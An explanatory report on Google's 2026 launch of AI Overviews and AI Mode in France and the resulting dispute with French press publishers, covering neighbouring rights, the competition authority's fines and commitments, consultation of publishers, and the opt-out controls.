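# Google's launch of AI Overviews in France and the dispute with press publishers

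## What did Google launch in France in July 2026?

On 22 July 2026, Google launched two AI search features in France. AI Overviews are short AI-written summaries that answer a query on the results page, usually above the ordinary links. AI Mode is a conversational search in which users ask a question, read a written answer and can then ask another. Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, announced the launch on LinkedIn and invited people in France to try both features on desktop, on mobile or in the Google app, the marketing news site PPC Land reported that day.

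Both products were already available in other countries. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 and brought them to nine European countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain, on 26 March 2025. Two months later a Google vice president, Budaraju (2025), announced that they had reached more than 200 countries and territories. AI Mode passed 200 countries and territories on 7 October 2025. By that month, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), AI Overviews were available in every EU member state except France.

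Some reports get these dates wrong or leave them unclear. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *French Newspapers File Complaint Against Google Over AI-Generated Summaries* (2026) puts the French launch in July 2024, two years too early. Journal du Net's launch-day article, *Google lance AI Overviews en France sans concertation avec les éditeurs* (2026), dates the expansion to 200 countries to "the end of May", which readers would take to mean May 2026 but was in fact May 2025. Phonandroid's *Aperçu IA et Mode IA en France* dates the European arrival of both features to October 2025, which is correct for AI Mode but not for AI Overviews.

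Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July, but few people saw a summary that day. Pascal and My (2026) wrote in *Google Overview lands in France*, published on the Paris listings site Sortir à Paris, that the roll-out would take several days and that readers might notice nothing at first. On 30 July Search Engine Roundtable (2026), a site that follows changes to Google's results, reported a search specialist's observation that the summaries had appeared in France only over the previous few days. Comparisons of a news site's traffic before and after the launch need to allow for this lag of about a week.

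Google released some smaller tools at the same time. *Google lance aujourd'hui la plus grosse révolution de son histoire* (Boero, 2026) lists Search Live, which lets people search with whatever their phone's camera is filming. Users can also now drop a photo or file into the search box. The dispute with the press concerns the two main features.

### From query to answer

Google's guides for website owners explain how a query leads to a summary, using the example of a user who types "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds".

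Google's systems first determine whether to show a summary. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, AI Overviews appear only where they add something to classic search, and they "often don't trigger". A user who types only the name of a smartphone, for instance, gets the usual links and no summary.

If a summary seems worthwhile, the software looks for material. It may first generate several related searches and run them at once, which Google calls "query fan-out". For the lawn example, Google explains in its newer guide that these might include searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. A page can therefore become a source for the summary because it answers a question the user never asked, and a page that ranks well for the user's original wording is not guaranteed to be included.

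The searches use Google's index, the stored copy of the web that also supplies its ordinary results. Google's ranking systems select relevant and recent pages, and its Gemini model uses the information in them to write the answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or "grounding". It happens anew for each query, whereas training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of text, happens long beforehand. The difference matters to news publishers because a model trained last year has no information about this morning's events, so a summary of them has to rely on pages published this morning.

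Publishers do not need to apply to take part. A page is eligible if Google has indexed it and may show it in search with a snippet, the line or two of text under an ordinary link. The site must also be included in the generative features, which it is unless the owner opts out in Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners.

The summary sits below the search bar and above the ordinary search results. Its sources appear in a box at the side or behind a small icon at the end of each paragraph.

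Users have less control over AI Overviews than site owners do. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes the summaries as a core feature of search that nobody can turn off. Users can select the "Web" filter after searching to see only text links. Google also warns there that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to check important information in more than one place.

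AI Mode uses much of the same technology as AI Overviews but gives much longer answers. It has its own tab and web address, and it accepts typed questions, speech, images and PDF files. It splits a question into subtopics, searches for them simultaneously and combines the results into one response with links. Google says it may show a set of web links instead when confidence in the quality of an answer is too low. At the French launch, AI Mode ran on Gemini 3.5. Because AI Mode and AI Overviews may use different models and techniques, they can give different answers to the same question and link to different sites.

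The bigger difference for publishers is that AI Mode replaces the page of traditional results with a written response, and the links inside that response are the main route to other websites. Readers who see an AI Overview can still scroll to the traditional results on the same page. A user who types a follow-up question beneath an AI Overview moves into AI Mode, and the context of the first search carries over.

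Whether a person sees these features depends on where they are, not on the country on their account. PPC Land found this rule in a May 2026 thread on Google's help forum, in which a traveller asked why the summaries had vanished on arrival in France. Before the launch, a person who saw summaries when searching from Madrid would have seen none from Paris. In late June 2026, Google's lists of supported languages and countries already included French, Belgium, Switzerland and Monaco. A reader in Brussels could therefore get a summary in French well before a reader in Lille could, and French newspapers' articles may already have served as sources for it.

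### Clicks, impressions and money

Arguments about how the summaries affect the press repeatedly use four terms: impressions, organic clicks, click-through rate and zero-click searches. Suppose 1,000 people search for a crêpe recipe, and a newspaper's recipe page appears in the results each time. An impression is one display of a publisher's link or content on a Google page, whether or not anyone clicks, so the newspaper has 1,000 impressions. If 200 of those people click its link, it gets 200 organic clicks, which are clicks on unpaid results rather than advertisements. Its click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions, which is 200 / 1,000, or 20%. Another 450 people click on some other site, and the remaining 350 click on nothing, so their searches are zero-click searches.

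If Google adds a summary that gives the quantities and the method, the newspaper's link still appears 1,000 times, so impressions are unchanged, but only 120 people click it, 380 go elsewhere and 500 leave without clicking. The click-through rate has dropped from 20% to 12%, which is a fall of 8 percentage points or a loss of 40% of the visits. The second figure sounds much worse, and it is the one that matters to the newspaper's accounts.

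Zero-click searches happen without AI too, because people who want tomorrow's temperature or the date of Easter often have no reason to leave the results page. ARY News' *Google wants its search bar to act on your behalf with AI* reports that the American publisher Penske Media, in a lawsuit against Google, put the share of Google searches that end without a click at 58%. That figure comes from a party to the lawsuit and covers searches of every kind. Publishers worry that an AI-written summary can answer questions that used to require an article.

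Visits from search engines earn a news site money mainly through advertisements and subscriptions. More visits mean more advertisements shown, and some visitors return, reach the limit on free articles and subscribe, though most never do. Google tells site owners that people who come through its AI features may be more inclined to stay, subscribe or buy. It has also said that clicks from pages with AI Overviews are "higher quality", meaning that users are more likely to spend longer on the site. Its guide gives no figures for that statement, and the remaining visits would have to be worth much more to make up for losing 80 out of 200.

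The French newsletter writer sylvaindeaure (2026), in *Le jour d'après*, describes the older arrangement as a simple contract. For twenty years, publishers let Google copy their content, Google sent them visitors, and AdSense, Google's advertising service for websites, turned those visitors into revenue. No one signed such a contract, but the idea explains why most publishers tolerated the copying and why they see a feature that uses their content and sends them fewer visitors as a breach.

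### The neighbouring right and the parties to the dispute

French publishers' second source of income from Google is payment under the neighbouring right, a legal right related to copyright. It lets press publishers and news agencies authorise or forbid online services' reuse of their publications, and be paid for it. The right comes from Article 15 of the European Union's April 2019 copyright directive, which France wrote into national law on 24 July 2019, according to a 2026 French Sénat report. Google has since signed agreements under this right with 450 French press publishers, according to *Recherche en ligne*, a June 2026 Agence France-Presse dispatch on Boursorama.

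The Alliance de la presse d'information générale (APIG) represents nearly 300 newspaper titles, according to Euronews (2026), and lodged a complaint against Google in August. Its president, Marc Feuillée, is also chief executive of the Figaro group.

Three other organisations, Geste, Spiil and the CPA, responded on the day of the launch with a joint statement, GESTE's *Déploiement d'AI Overviews et AI Mode en France* (2026). Geste, founded in 1987, brings together about a hundred online publishers, including broadcasters and music platforms as well as the press. Spiil is the union of the independent online press, and its 250 member companies put out 350 publications, many of them far smaller than the papers in APIG. The CPA represents digital marketing businesses, which depend on website traffic as publishers do but do not hold the neighbouring right. The signatories therefore share the worry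 about clicks more fully than the worry about payment. The groups are not all entirely separate, since Geste's president, Bertrand Gié, runs the news division at Figaro, the group that Feuillée heads.

Two public authorities matter most on the French side. The Autorité de la concurrence (the Autorité), the competition authority, has fined Google twice in disputes over press content and oversees the binding promises Google made in 2022 about negotiating with the press. Shortly before the launch, on 8 July 2026, it ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook, to negotiate in good faith with publishers and agencies, after complaints from APIG and a society that manages press rights, as it announced in *Droits voisins* (2026). Arcom, which regulates broadcasting and digital communication, matters to the dispute mainly as a source of evidence. APIG relied on an Arcom estimate of lost traffic when it announced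 its complaint, as reported in News' *French press body asks competition watchdog to take action over Google AI* (2026).

Sébastien Missoffe, who runs Google France, called the launch a major revolution for users and said the company believed the regulatory obstacles were gone. Reid wrote that the features support a thriving open web and that site owners would have control over how their content appears in them.

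Publishers' first concern is losing readers. In a joint statement, Geste, Spiil and the CPA predicted fewer clicks, fewer readers and less revenue, while Google's answers continue to draw on publishers' content. Some weeks before the launch, the head of a regional newspaper group told Agence France-Presse anonymously that the group would lose 30% of its traffic from Google on the day the summaries arrived. The group head had an interest in the outcome and made this forecast before any effect could be measured in France.

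Publishers also fear that Google will pay them less under the neighbouring right. Journal du Net reported their concern that payments will fall if audiences do, but the two may be less closely linked. Journal du Net's *Google va déployer ses fonctionnalités d'intelligence artificielle AI Mode et AI Overviews* reports that Google told publishers before the launch that it would pay by total impressions, counting one each time a summary cites a publication with a link to its site. Under that method, the crêpe recipe could lose 80 visits without reducing the newspaper's neighbouring-right payments. But a newspaper that the summaries rarely cite would collect few of the new impressions, and one that opts out would collect none, as Google confirmed in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. Such a newspaper could still lose readers to summaries built from other people's articles.

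## Why did the feature reach France two years after the United States?

French users got AI Overviews 26 months after Americans and almost 16 months after Germans, Italians and Spaniards. Before the launch, Tom's Guide (2026) pointed out that language was not the obstacle, since the summaries already worked in French in Belgium and Switzerland.

The 2019 law on the neighbouring right, to which Tom's Guide attributes the delay, cannot fully explain it, because the law implements an EU directive that also binds Germany, Italy and Spain, where Google launched the feature in March 2025. France's competition authority, the Autorité, had pressed Google harder over the right. By the time AI Overviews appeared in the United States, the Autorité had imposed both of its fines and the 2022 commitments were in force. Most accounts of the delay cite those commitments.

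### From the 2019 law to the first fine

The law of 24 July 2019 gave publishers a right to be paid but left the amount to negotiation. In response, Google stopped showing extracts from articles unless the publisher licensed them for free, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 20-MC-01 du 9 avril 2020* (2020). Most publishers granted the free licence and so received no payment for the extracts.

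In November 2019 the magazine publishers' union SEPM, APIG and Agence France-Presse complained to the Autorité and asked for interim measures, temporary orders a competition authority can impose before it decides a case. The Autorité agreed on 9 April 2020 and ordered Google to negotiate in good faith over the press content shown in Search, Google News and Discover, Google's personalised feed of articles. It also ordered Google not to let the negotiations affect how it indexed, ranked and displayed that content.

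Google appealed, and on 8 October 2020 the Paris Court of Appeal rejected its arguments but added a sentence to the order on indexing, ranking and display. The addition allowed Google to improve its services and introduce new ones, provided that this had no adverse consequences, direct or indirect, for the publishers and agencies in the negotiations. The judges did not have AI summaries in mind, but a version of that sentence still binds Google.

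Before the court had ruled, the complainants returned to the Autorité de la concurrence, arguing that Google was ignoring the orders. The Autorité agreed and fined Google €500 million on 12 July 2021. Its *The Autorité accepts Google's commitments* gives the reasons. For almost the whole three-month negotiating period, Google had steered the talks towards a licence for Showcase, a new service built on full articles. Publishers who wanted a price for the existing uses of their content could not get one. Google had also refused to pay titles that lacked an official certificate for general and political news, or to pay agencies for material that newspapers republished.

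Google and the Autorité also disagreed about which revenue to count. Google counted only the advertising on search pages where press content appeared. The Autorité thought it should also count indirect revenue. People who come to Google for news leave data that helps it target advertisements, and they may click on paid links in later searches.

The Autorité found that Google had broken several orders, including the one on indexing, ranking and display. It also set a penalty of €300,000 a day if Google still had not complied two months after a complainant formally asked to reopen talks.

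### What Google promised in 2022

In December 2021 the Autorité's investigators sent Google a preliminary assessment raising concerns that it had imposed unfair terms, treated very different publishers identically by paying none of them, and used free licences to get around the law. Google replied six days later by offering commitments. Under French procedure, if the Autorité accepts the commitments a company proposes, it closes the case without deciding whether the company broke the law.

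The first offer was not good enough. France's note in the OECD's *Coopération lors de la conception de mesures correctives en matière de concurrence* (2025) describes six weeks of public comment, two hearings and ten changes before Google filed its final version on 9 May 2022. The Autorité accepted it on 21 June. In the English text of a later decision, the Autorité de la concurrence (2025) sets out seven commitments:

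1. Google negotiates payment in good faith with any publisher or agency that asks, on transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria. It must make an offer, though the offer may be zero, and must update the amount every year by 1 February. Products that did not exist when the publisher asked to negotiate stay out of the talks unless the publisher wants them in.
2. Google provides the information that a publisher needs to judge the offer. A basic set, including impressions, click-through rates and revenue data, is due within 10 working days, or 15 for collective talks. Google has another 15 working days to answer follow-up questions.
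3. While talks or arbitration last, Google keeps displaying the publisher's content as it did on the day the publisher asked to negotiate.
4. Google makes its offer within three months. If the two sides cannot agree, either can ask an arbitral tribunal to set the price.
5. Neither the existence of the talks nor their outcome affects how Google indexes, ranks or displays the publisher's content.
6. The talks do not affect any other business between Google and the publisher, and Google negotiates payment for the neighbouring right separately from other deals.
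7. Publishers that already had an agreement or an offer can start again under the new rules without penalty.

An independent trustee, the firm Accuracy, monitors the negotiations and reports to the Autorité every quarter. Google must follow the trustee's opinions on certain disputes, such as whether a request for more data is relevant, but publishers can reject them. If a case goes to arbitration, a publisher can ask Google to pay the arbitrators.

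The commitments run for five years, and the Autorité can renew them once for another five if it gives reasons. They became binding on 27 July 2022, when Google received the decision, so the first term ends in late July 2027. Before the French launch, Marc Feuillée, APIG's president, wondered in Journal du Net whether the commitments still protected publishers. They were still in force when Google launched AI Overviews in France, with a year of the first term left.

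### The 2024 fine and what happened with Bard

Google launched Bard, the chatbot it now calls Gemini, in France on 13 July 2023. A week later, the Autorité decided on its own initiative to examine whether Google was keeping its promises. In December, Google agreed not to contest the investigators' findings, without admitting guilt, and the Autorité fined it €250 million on 15 March 2024. The fine was less than 1% of the legal maximum of €26.86 billion, a tenth of the group's worldwide revenue.

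According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 24-D-03 du 15 mars 2024* (2024), Google had broken four of the seven commitments: to negotiate in good faith on fair criteria, to give publishers information, to make a proper offer within three months, and to keep the talks separate from other business. It had also failed to cooperate with the trustee. The breaches ran from the day the commitments took effect until the investigators' report of 13 October 2023.

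Most of the decision is about money and has little to do with AI. Google calculated one overall payment for the French press and divided it according to each site's share of search traffic. For Search, it split a results page's advertising revenue equally among the ordinary results and applied a percentage to the press's portion. If a page earned €1 and showed ten results, three of them from the press, Google applied the percentage to €0.30. A publisher could ask for its own traffic figure but not for the total Google divided it by, so neither the publishers nor the trustee could check an offer by recalculating it.

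The Autorité also criticized Google for paying nothing for results that showed only a headline, although these made up 20% to 30% of Google News impressions in September 2022. It also objected to Google treating indirect revenue as a small supplement, when the Court of Appeal had described it as the larger part. As part of the settlement, Google offered to set indirect revenue at no less than direct revenue from Search.

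The shorter part on Bard matters more for AI Overviews. Google told the investigators that PaLM 2, the model behind Bard, was trained partly on material from the websites of publishers and news agencies. When they asked whether any of it was French, Google did not say. Bard also used press content when answering users' questions. It sent a query to Google Search and drew on the results, the same "grounding" step that AI Overviews use.

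Google had not told publishers or the Autorité about any of this, even though it was collecting training data while it and the Autorité were discussing the commitments. The Autorité held that this silence broke Google's promise of transparency. It did not decide whether the neighbouring right covers an AI service's use of articles, and therefore whether Google owed money for that use.

The Autorité also found that Google had tied the payment talks to an unrelated product, despite promising to keep them separate. Until 28 September 2023, a publisher could keep its articles out of Bard only by blocking Google's crawler, the program that collects web pages. Blocking it would also have removed the articles from Search, where their display was what the publisher was negotiating payment for.

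Google then introduced Google-Extended, an instruction that site owners can add to their settings to refuse Bard while staying in Search. It did not work well at first. On 10 October 2023, the investigators asked Bard for the day's main news from the broadcaster TF1, which had already added the instruction to its sites. Bard gave a detailed answer and named those sites as sources.

This decision came two months before Google launched AI Overviews in the United States. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Google and the French Neighbouring Rights Saga* (2024) welcomed the Autorité's flexibility in applying an earlier commitment to a recent development, but said this flexibility also created uncertainty for large platforms. The Autorité announced that it would remain watchful over Gemini and Google's other AI services. AI Overviews also ground their answers in press articles, so launching them in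 France in 2024 without notifying publishers or giving them a workable way to refuse would have repeated both of the faults for which the Autorité had just fined Google.

### How a promise about display could hold up a summary

The Bard findings concern notifying publishers and letting them refuse. Journal du Net says a different promise blocked Google, namely that negotiations would not affect how press content is indexed, ranked or presented. It is not obvious why that promise would stop Google from adding a summary to the page.

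Suppose a regional newspaper asks to negotiate with Google on 1 March, when its articles appear in Search as a headline, two lines of text and a small photo. Google has promised to keep that display unchanged until the talks or the arbitration end. On 1 April, with the talks still open, Google adds a summary that draws on the newspaper's reporting and pushes the newspaper's link down the screen. Google could argue that it has kept its promise because the link looks the same as before. The newspaper could argue that Google has broken the promise, because the reporting now appears in a form the newspaper never accepted, above a link that fewer people will see.

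Google's separate promise of neutral indexing, ranking and display contains an exception for innovation. The judges' 2020 version allowed new services only if they did not harm the interests of the publishers in the talks. The 2022 version rules out only harm that arises "because of or in connection with those negotiations", which is a much easier condition for Google to meet. If a newspaper loses a fifth of its clicks because readers are content with the summary, a newspaper with no talks under way would have lost them too, so Google can argue that the product caused the harm, not the negotiations.

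The newspaper can reply that it must now bargain with less traffic than it had when the talks began, and that if its place in the summaries depends on signing new terms, the outcome of the talks does affect how Google displays its articles. Both readings seem reasonable to me, and the Autorité did not choose between them in its decisions up to 2024. The investigators accused Google in October 2023 of breaking the promise to keep the display unchanged during talks, but the final decision does not include that breach.

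Either way, the two display promises could delay a launch but not forbid one, because they apply only while a publisher is negotiating. The delay could still be long. One set of talks can last three months and then go to arbitration, and Google has agreements with about 450 French publishers, whose payments it must update every year. If Google had waited until no publisher was negotiating, it might have had to wait until the commitments expired.

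### Which explanation fits?

According to Journal du Net, the display promise held Google back and the 2024 fine made it cautious. Both reasons explain why France waited when Germany did not, since Google made its promises only to the French authority. But Journal du Net names no source for this account, and the first reason does not fit well with how the launch happened. Journal du Net's launch-day headline said Google went ahead without consulting publishers, which does not suggest that the two sides had settled their terms first. If the lack of a settlement blocked the summaries in 2025, it should have blocked them on 22 July 2026 too, unless Google had since reinterpreted its promise or believed its new offer fulfilled that promise.

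A second explanation is that France kept the product out until Google struck a deal. Phonandroid's *Google est sur le point de lancer en France sa grande révolution* describes two years of negotiations with the French authorities and, citing the newspaper Ouest-France, an agreement with publishers. There are reasons to doubt both claims. The Autorité's four decisions on Google and the press all predate the American launch, and none of them bans AI summaries. Feuillée was still hoping to sign a collective agreement shortly before the launch, and in August, according to the Swiss news outlet Blick, APIG complained that Google had presented publishers with a fait accompli. In late June, Google had sent its partner publishers a letter announcing the launch, and Phonandroid may have mistaken an offer for an agreement.

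Google has explained the delay only briefly. In May 2026 the Google executive James Manyika criticised France's approach to AI regulation as bad for French users, according to StreamingMeme's *Google's James Manyika criticizes France's AI regulatory stance* (2026), which summarises an article in Le Monde. Two months later Sébastien Missoffe, the head of Google France, told Agence France-Presse that there had been regulatory "blocages" which "we think" Google has lifted. He did not say which rule had caused them or what had changed.

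The public record shows only a slight change to the rules in 2026. The page for the Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision 22-D-13 du 21 juin 2022* (2022) lists new versions of two annexes, on the data that Google and publishers exchange, in force since 31 March 2026. Nothing on the page connects them to AI Overviews or loosens the commitments on how content is displayed. *French Google case sets example on how commitments can catch new AI* (Ferrari, 2026) reports that in May a French competition official still presented the commitments as a framework that can catch new uses of AI, and said that a review would follow in 2027. This suggests that the authority had not recently cleared AI Overviews.

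Google's offer changed much more than the rules did. In its June letter, Tom's Guide reports, Google promised publishers a choice about whether to appear in the AI answers, a separate count of AI impressions, and payment under the neighbouring right. In 2023, it had not told publishers that Bard used their articles or given them a usable way to refuse. The new terms address both complaints fairly directly, and offering payment meant Google no longer had to wait for a decision on whether the neighbouring right covers AI.

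The most likely explanation is that Google held back in France because it risked a third fine for breaking commitments it had made only there, and launched once it judged that its offer addressed the 2024 objections. This is an inference from the dates and the terms, as neither Google nor the Autorité has published a reason for the delay or for the eventual launch. Missoffe's "we think" suggests that Google was relying on its own reading of the commitments and had no formal clearance from the Autorité.

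## Were publishers consulted before the launch?

Google notified French publishers in writing about three weeks before it launched AI Overviews and AI Mode, and it launched both without a new agreement with them. The events in between are harder to establish, partly because the two sides use words such as "discussion" and "negotiation" loosely.

In this section, Google "notifies" publishers when it tells them what it is going to do, and "consults" them when it asks for views that could still change the plan. The two sides "negotiate" when each can propose terms and respond to the other's, and they have an "agreement" once both accept the same terms.

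The best-known version of the charge that Google acted "without consultation" is Journal du Net's launch-day headline, which used the phrase "sans concertation". "Concertation" usually means working something out together beforehand, which is more than asking for an opinion. In the article itself, Journal du Net reports that talks had opened and that Google did not wait for them to finish.

### The letter of 29 June

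Google announced the launch in a letter to the French publishers it already pays under the neighbouring right. The newspaper Ouest-France revealed the letter on 29 June 2026, but accounts differ on when Google sent it. *Google brings AI Overviews and AI Mode to France* (2026), from the e-commerce news site Shopifreaks, dates it to early July. That is too late, because Clubic's *Google va faire entrer son moteur de recherche dans l'ère d'AI Overviews* (2026) reported the planned launch on the morning of 30 June. *L'arrivée d'AI Overviews et d'AI Mode en France* (2026), a marketing guide from the software company Positive User, cites the Ouest-France article and dates the letter to Monday 29 June, so Google sent it on the day it became public.

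On the same day, according to Tom's Guide's *La recherche Google telle que vous la connaissez disparaît en France* (2026), a Paris court ordered Google to pay €126 million in damages to Le Figaro, Prisma Média, the Les Échos-Le Parisien group and the video site Dailymotion for anticompetitive practices in online advertising. Several large groups in the industry had therefore just won a case against Google as it was making its offer.

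Tom's Guide says the letter went to some 450 publishers. Google's figure, from an announcement with the rights society DVP, is more than 450 publications. One company can own many publications, so the letter may have gone to far fewer companies.

Google made three promises in the letter:

1. Each publisher could choose whether to appear in the AI answers.
2. Google would count impressions from the AI features separately from those in ordinary search.
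3. Google would pay for press content in the summaries under the neighbouring right, and the 450 publishers with existing agreements would all benefit.

Publishers also received a file of nearly 100 pages on the new payment method, Journal du Net reported on 1 July. The file was meant to help them decide whether to take part. An unnamed source close to the matter told the outlet that Google would offer every publication with a neighbouring-right agreement a contract update covering the new way of displaying its articles. No publisher had publicly accepted the update at that point.

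The promised setting that lets publishers refuse was still in testing. PPC Land reports that Google published its documentation on 20 July, just two days before the launch, when only some site owners had access. The promised separate statistics would cover impressions, but publishers also wanted data on clicks. The reported payment terms did not make clear whether publications without an existing agreement would receive anything.

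Google did not give a launch date either. It said only that the features would arrive during the summer, by 23 September. It launched them on 22 July, 23 days after the letter and nine weeks before the latest date it had given.

### Did publishers find out with everyone else?

On launch day, Geste, the CPA and Spiil said in a joint statement that businesses on the open web had learned of the launch at the same time as users. The next day the FNPS, which represents the specialist press, said the new features were disrupting its members' hard-won agreements "sans préavis" (without notice).

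Publishers knew the features were coming, so either complaint is wrong if it means that they did not. The letter had gone out in June, and Ouest-France reported on it. Marc Feuillée, who heads both APIG and the Figaro group, discussed the coming launch with Journal du Net three weeks before it happened, and the president of Geste works for the same group. mind Media's *AI Overviews en France* (2026) reports that publishers had been preparing for two years, collecting audience data and legal evidence they could use in negotiations or in court.

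The three groups also make a narrower, more convincing complaint that Google announced no timetable and did not warn the industry that the launch was imminent. The summer window was a rough timetable, but it covered 12 weeks, and no public document shows that Google told publishers the exact date in advance. The date mattered because a newspaper that wanted to stay out of the summaries from the start had to have its setting in place before the launch, and one that wanted to measure their effect had to record its normal traffic first.

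Some members of the three groups may also have received no letter. The CPA's digital marketing businesses do not hold the neighbouring right, and independent sites without a Google agreement were not among the 450. Press reports may have been their only warning.

A source close to publishers told mind Media that the midsummer launch was no accident, implying that Google wanted to launch while publishers were away. The source gave no evidence of that motive, and Google had announced in June that it would launch in the summer. But the late July launch meant that publishers had to organise their response during the French holidays.

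### Could publishers still change anything?

GESTE and its partners, which represent publishers, acknowledge "exchanges" with Google in the days before the launch. They say that they and other organisations had sent Google many questions. They wanted to know on what conditions Google would use their content, how they could refuse, what would happen to their visibility and audience, and what guarantees they would have. They considered Google's replies unsatisfactory and insufficiently documented. This wording suggests that Google replied to at least some of the questions.

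The 100-page file would not have settled most of them, since it dealt with payment. Suppose a regional newspaper learns that the summaries cited it 50,000 times in a month, while its visits from Google fell by 5,000. Without the missing data on how many readers clicked on those citations, it cannot work out whether it would do better by staying in or leaving. The three groups made much the same point when they said that publishers could not yet make a fully informed choice.

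Consultation requires both answering people's questions and giving them some chance of changing the outcome. No public account identifies anything that Google changed between 29 June and 22 July because a French publisher asked for it. Google introduced the setting that lets publishers stay out of the summaries in response to the British competition regulator, as both GESTE and PPC Land point out.

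Fabrice Claverie, president of the magazine publishers' union SEPM, gave the harshest description of those weeks. Claverie told mind Media that there was no discussion or negotiation, only incomplete information about the coming launch. SEPM was already in a legal dispute with Google over the neighbouring right, so its relations with the company may have been worse than other publishers'.

Journal du Net wrote on 1 July that Google had held many discussions with French publishers, but it did not say which publishers took part or what they discussed. Those talks may have shaped Google's June offer, since it included payment for AI uses of articles, which French publishers had long wanted. If so, Google consulted some publishers privately before the letter. After the letter, the evidence suggests Google was explaining a plan it had already settled.

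### Were the two sides negotiating?

Feuillée told Journal du Net in early July that APIG wanted to sign a collective payment agreement with Google before the launch. On 22 July, Journal du Net reported that Feuillée regretted that there was no prior agreement and that publishers faced a "fait accompli". Feuillée also called for faster discussions between the two sides, which implies that some discussions were already under way.

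APIG gave a different account three weeks later, in a statement on 11 August. It said the launch came "before the start of transparent and good-faith negotiations" (quoted from the English translation, CEPIC's *Google's AI services*, 2026). According to APIG, Google had offered publishers a simple update to their existing licence, and the only alternative was a technical withdrawal that would cost them visibility.

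Google replied after APIG announced its complaint to the Autorité. According to a summary by the public relations agency Tyto in *AI Dispute Adds Heat to a Harsh Summer for the French Press* (2026), Google said it had given publishers notice, had offered them a different way of being paid and had not broken off talks. Duchêne's *Google AI summaries* (2026) reports that Google also said it had reassessed its payments to take proper account of press content in the two features.

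Google's August announcement of a new method for paying publishers most likely described the offer it had made in June. Publishers had received a long file about a new method by 1 July. Journal du Net's *Google annonce avoir modifié sa méthode de rémunération de la presse* (2026) could mislead readers because it places the announcement after the complaint, which makes the new method look like a concession.

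Google's and APIG's accounts are closer than they first appear. APIG says that transparent, good-faith negotiations had not started, which does not quite deny that the two sides talked. Google could have been holding talks that APIG considered neither transparent nor in good faith. An outsider would need to see the correspondence to decide between the accounts, including what data APIG requested, what Google supplied and whether Google would consider any terms other than its own. None of that is public, but the Autorité can ask for it, and Accuracy, the monitoring trustee, may already have some of it.

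The contract update alone does not settle whether publishers were consulted. An offer can open a negotiation if the other side has time to make a counter-offer and a reason to think it might succeed. Publishers had little time. If a group of them had asked to negotiate on 30 June, the day after the letter, the 2022 commitments would have given Google 15 working days to provide the basic data, until about 22 July, the day of the launch. Google would then have had another 15 working days to answer follow-up questions, and until the end of September to make its offer. It is not publicly known whether any publisher made such a request, and Google had already sent out its payment method. Even so, a launch near the end of the window would have fitted the commitments' schedule much better.

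Publishers also had less to bargain with once the features were live. Because inclusion is the default, a newspaper that had neither signed the update nor changed its settings could find its articles in the summaries on the first day. It could then no longer hope to trade its consent for better terms, and its remaining threat was to withdraw its articles and disappear from the summaries. I think this is the strongest reason to take the phrase "fait accompli" seriously, even if talks were under way.

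### No new agreement

The evidence is much clearer that the two sides had not reached an agreement. Feuillée said on launch day that there was none, and Google says it was still negotiating in August. Individual publishers may have accepted the update before 22 July, but none has said so publicly.

Google already had agreements with publishers before the launch. In January 2025, Google and APIG renewed a deal covering more than 300 titles. Google also extended its contract with DVP, under which 223 publications are paid for the use of their content in Search, Discover and Google News. Google could argue that these deals cover AI Overviews because AI Overviews are part of Search. But its offer to update the contracts suggests it thought they needed changing, at least on payment. Louis Dreyfus, who runs the Le Monde group, told Journal du Net that if Google wants additional rights to use publishers'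 content, it has to find a way to reach an agreement.

APIG reads the 2019 law as requiring permission before Google uses press content. PPC Land's *Google faces French complaint as AI summaries cut traffic* (2026) points out that, on that reading, a licence signed after the launch would not make up for the lack of one beforehand. The same article notes that the Autorité could examine whether Google opened negotiations before the launch even if it had not yet decided whether the neighbouring right covers AI summaries.

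Google at least notified publishers this time, which it had not done with Bard. But its 2022 commitments also require it to negotiate in good faith, and a letter sent 23 days before the launch does not show that it did.

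## Can a publisher keep its articles out of the summaries?

A French publisher can now keep its articles out of Google's AI answers and still appear in ordinary search by using an opt-out control in Search Console. Google opened the control to all websites on 31 August 2026, almost six weeks after the French launch. The control removes the publisher's own pages from the summaries, but Google can still write the summaries from other sites. Many publishers therefore doubt that using it would protect their traffic.

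### How the opt-out control works

The setting is in Search Console under Settings, in a section called "Search generative AI". It covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover together, so a newspaper cannot leave AI Overviews and stay in AI Mode. Google's *Search generative AI control*, the help page for the setting, gives three options:

1. Include: Google can link to the site in these features and use its articles to ground answers. This is the default.
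2. Exclude: Google does not link to the site in these features or use its pages as material for an answer.
3. Inherit: part of a site follows the setting of the larger site it belongs to.

The third option matters because Search Console can treat one site as several "properties". A property can be a whole domain, such as example.fr, or everything under one address, such as example.fr/recettes/. The smaller property uses the larger one's setting unless its owner gives it a separate one.

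A newspaper could therefore exclude evergreen content such as recipes and leave its news in the summaries. Google's help page contradicts PPC Land's report that the control works only for whole domains. But separate settings are practical only if the site's addresses sort articles by type. A newspaper that puts every article under example.fr/article/ can't easily separate recipes from politics.

Google says exclusion takes one or two days, and sometimes longer because its systems keep stored copies of pages. It also says the control does not affect ranking or inclusion elsewhere in Search. Publishers have little independent evidence about this. Phonandroid's *L'Europe s'inquiète pour les sites web* describes a questionnaire, obtained by Reuters, in which the European Commission asks publishers whether opting out reduces their visibility in ordinary results.

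Google expects to extend the control to more features. Chris Dicker, who runs the British publisher Candr Media, told Digiday in June that Google might one day include the whole Discover feed, which many publishers could not do without. For now, a site that opts out stays in the feed and loses only its place in the feed's AI features.

### What the older controls do

Site owners already had three other ways to limit Google's use of their pages. The noindex instruction removes a page from Search. Snippet limits shorten the text under an ordinary link, and the strictest, nosnippet, removes it. Google-Extended lets sites keep their pages from being used to train future Gemini models or to generate answers in the Gemini app. Google introduced it in September 2023 for sites that wanted to opt out of Bard.

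| Control | Ordinary search | AI summaries in Search | Training of future Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out control | No change | Removes the site | No effect |
| noindex | Removes the page | Removes the page | Not a training control |
| nosnippet | Keeps the link, removes the text under it | Removes the page | Not a training control |
| Google-Extended | No change | No effect | Keeps the site's content out |

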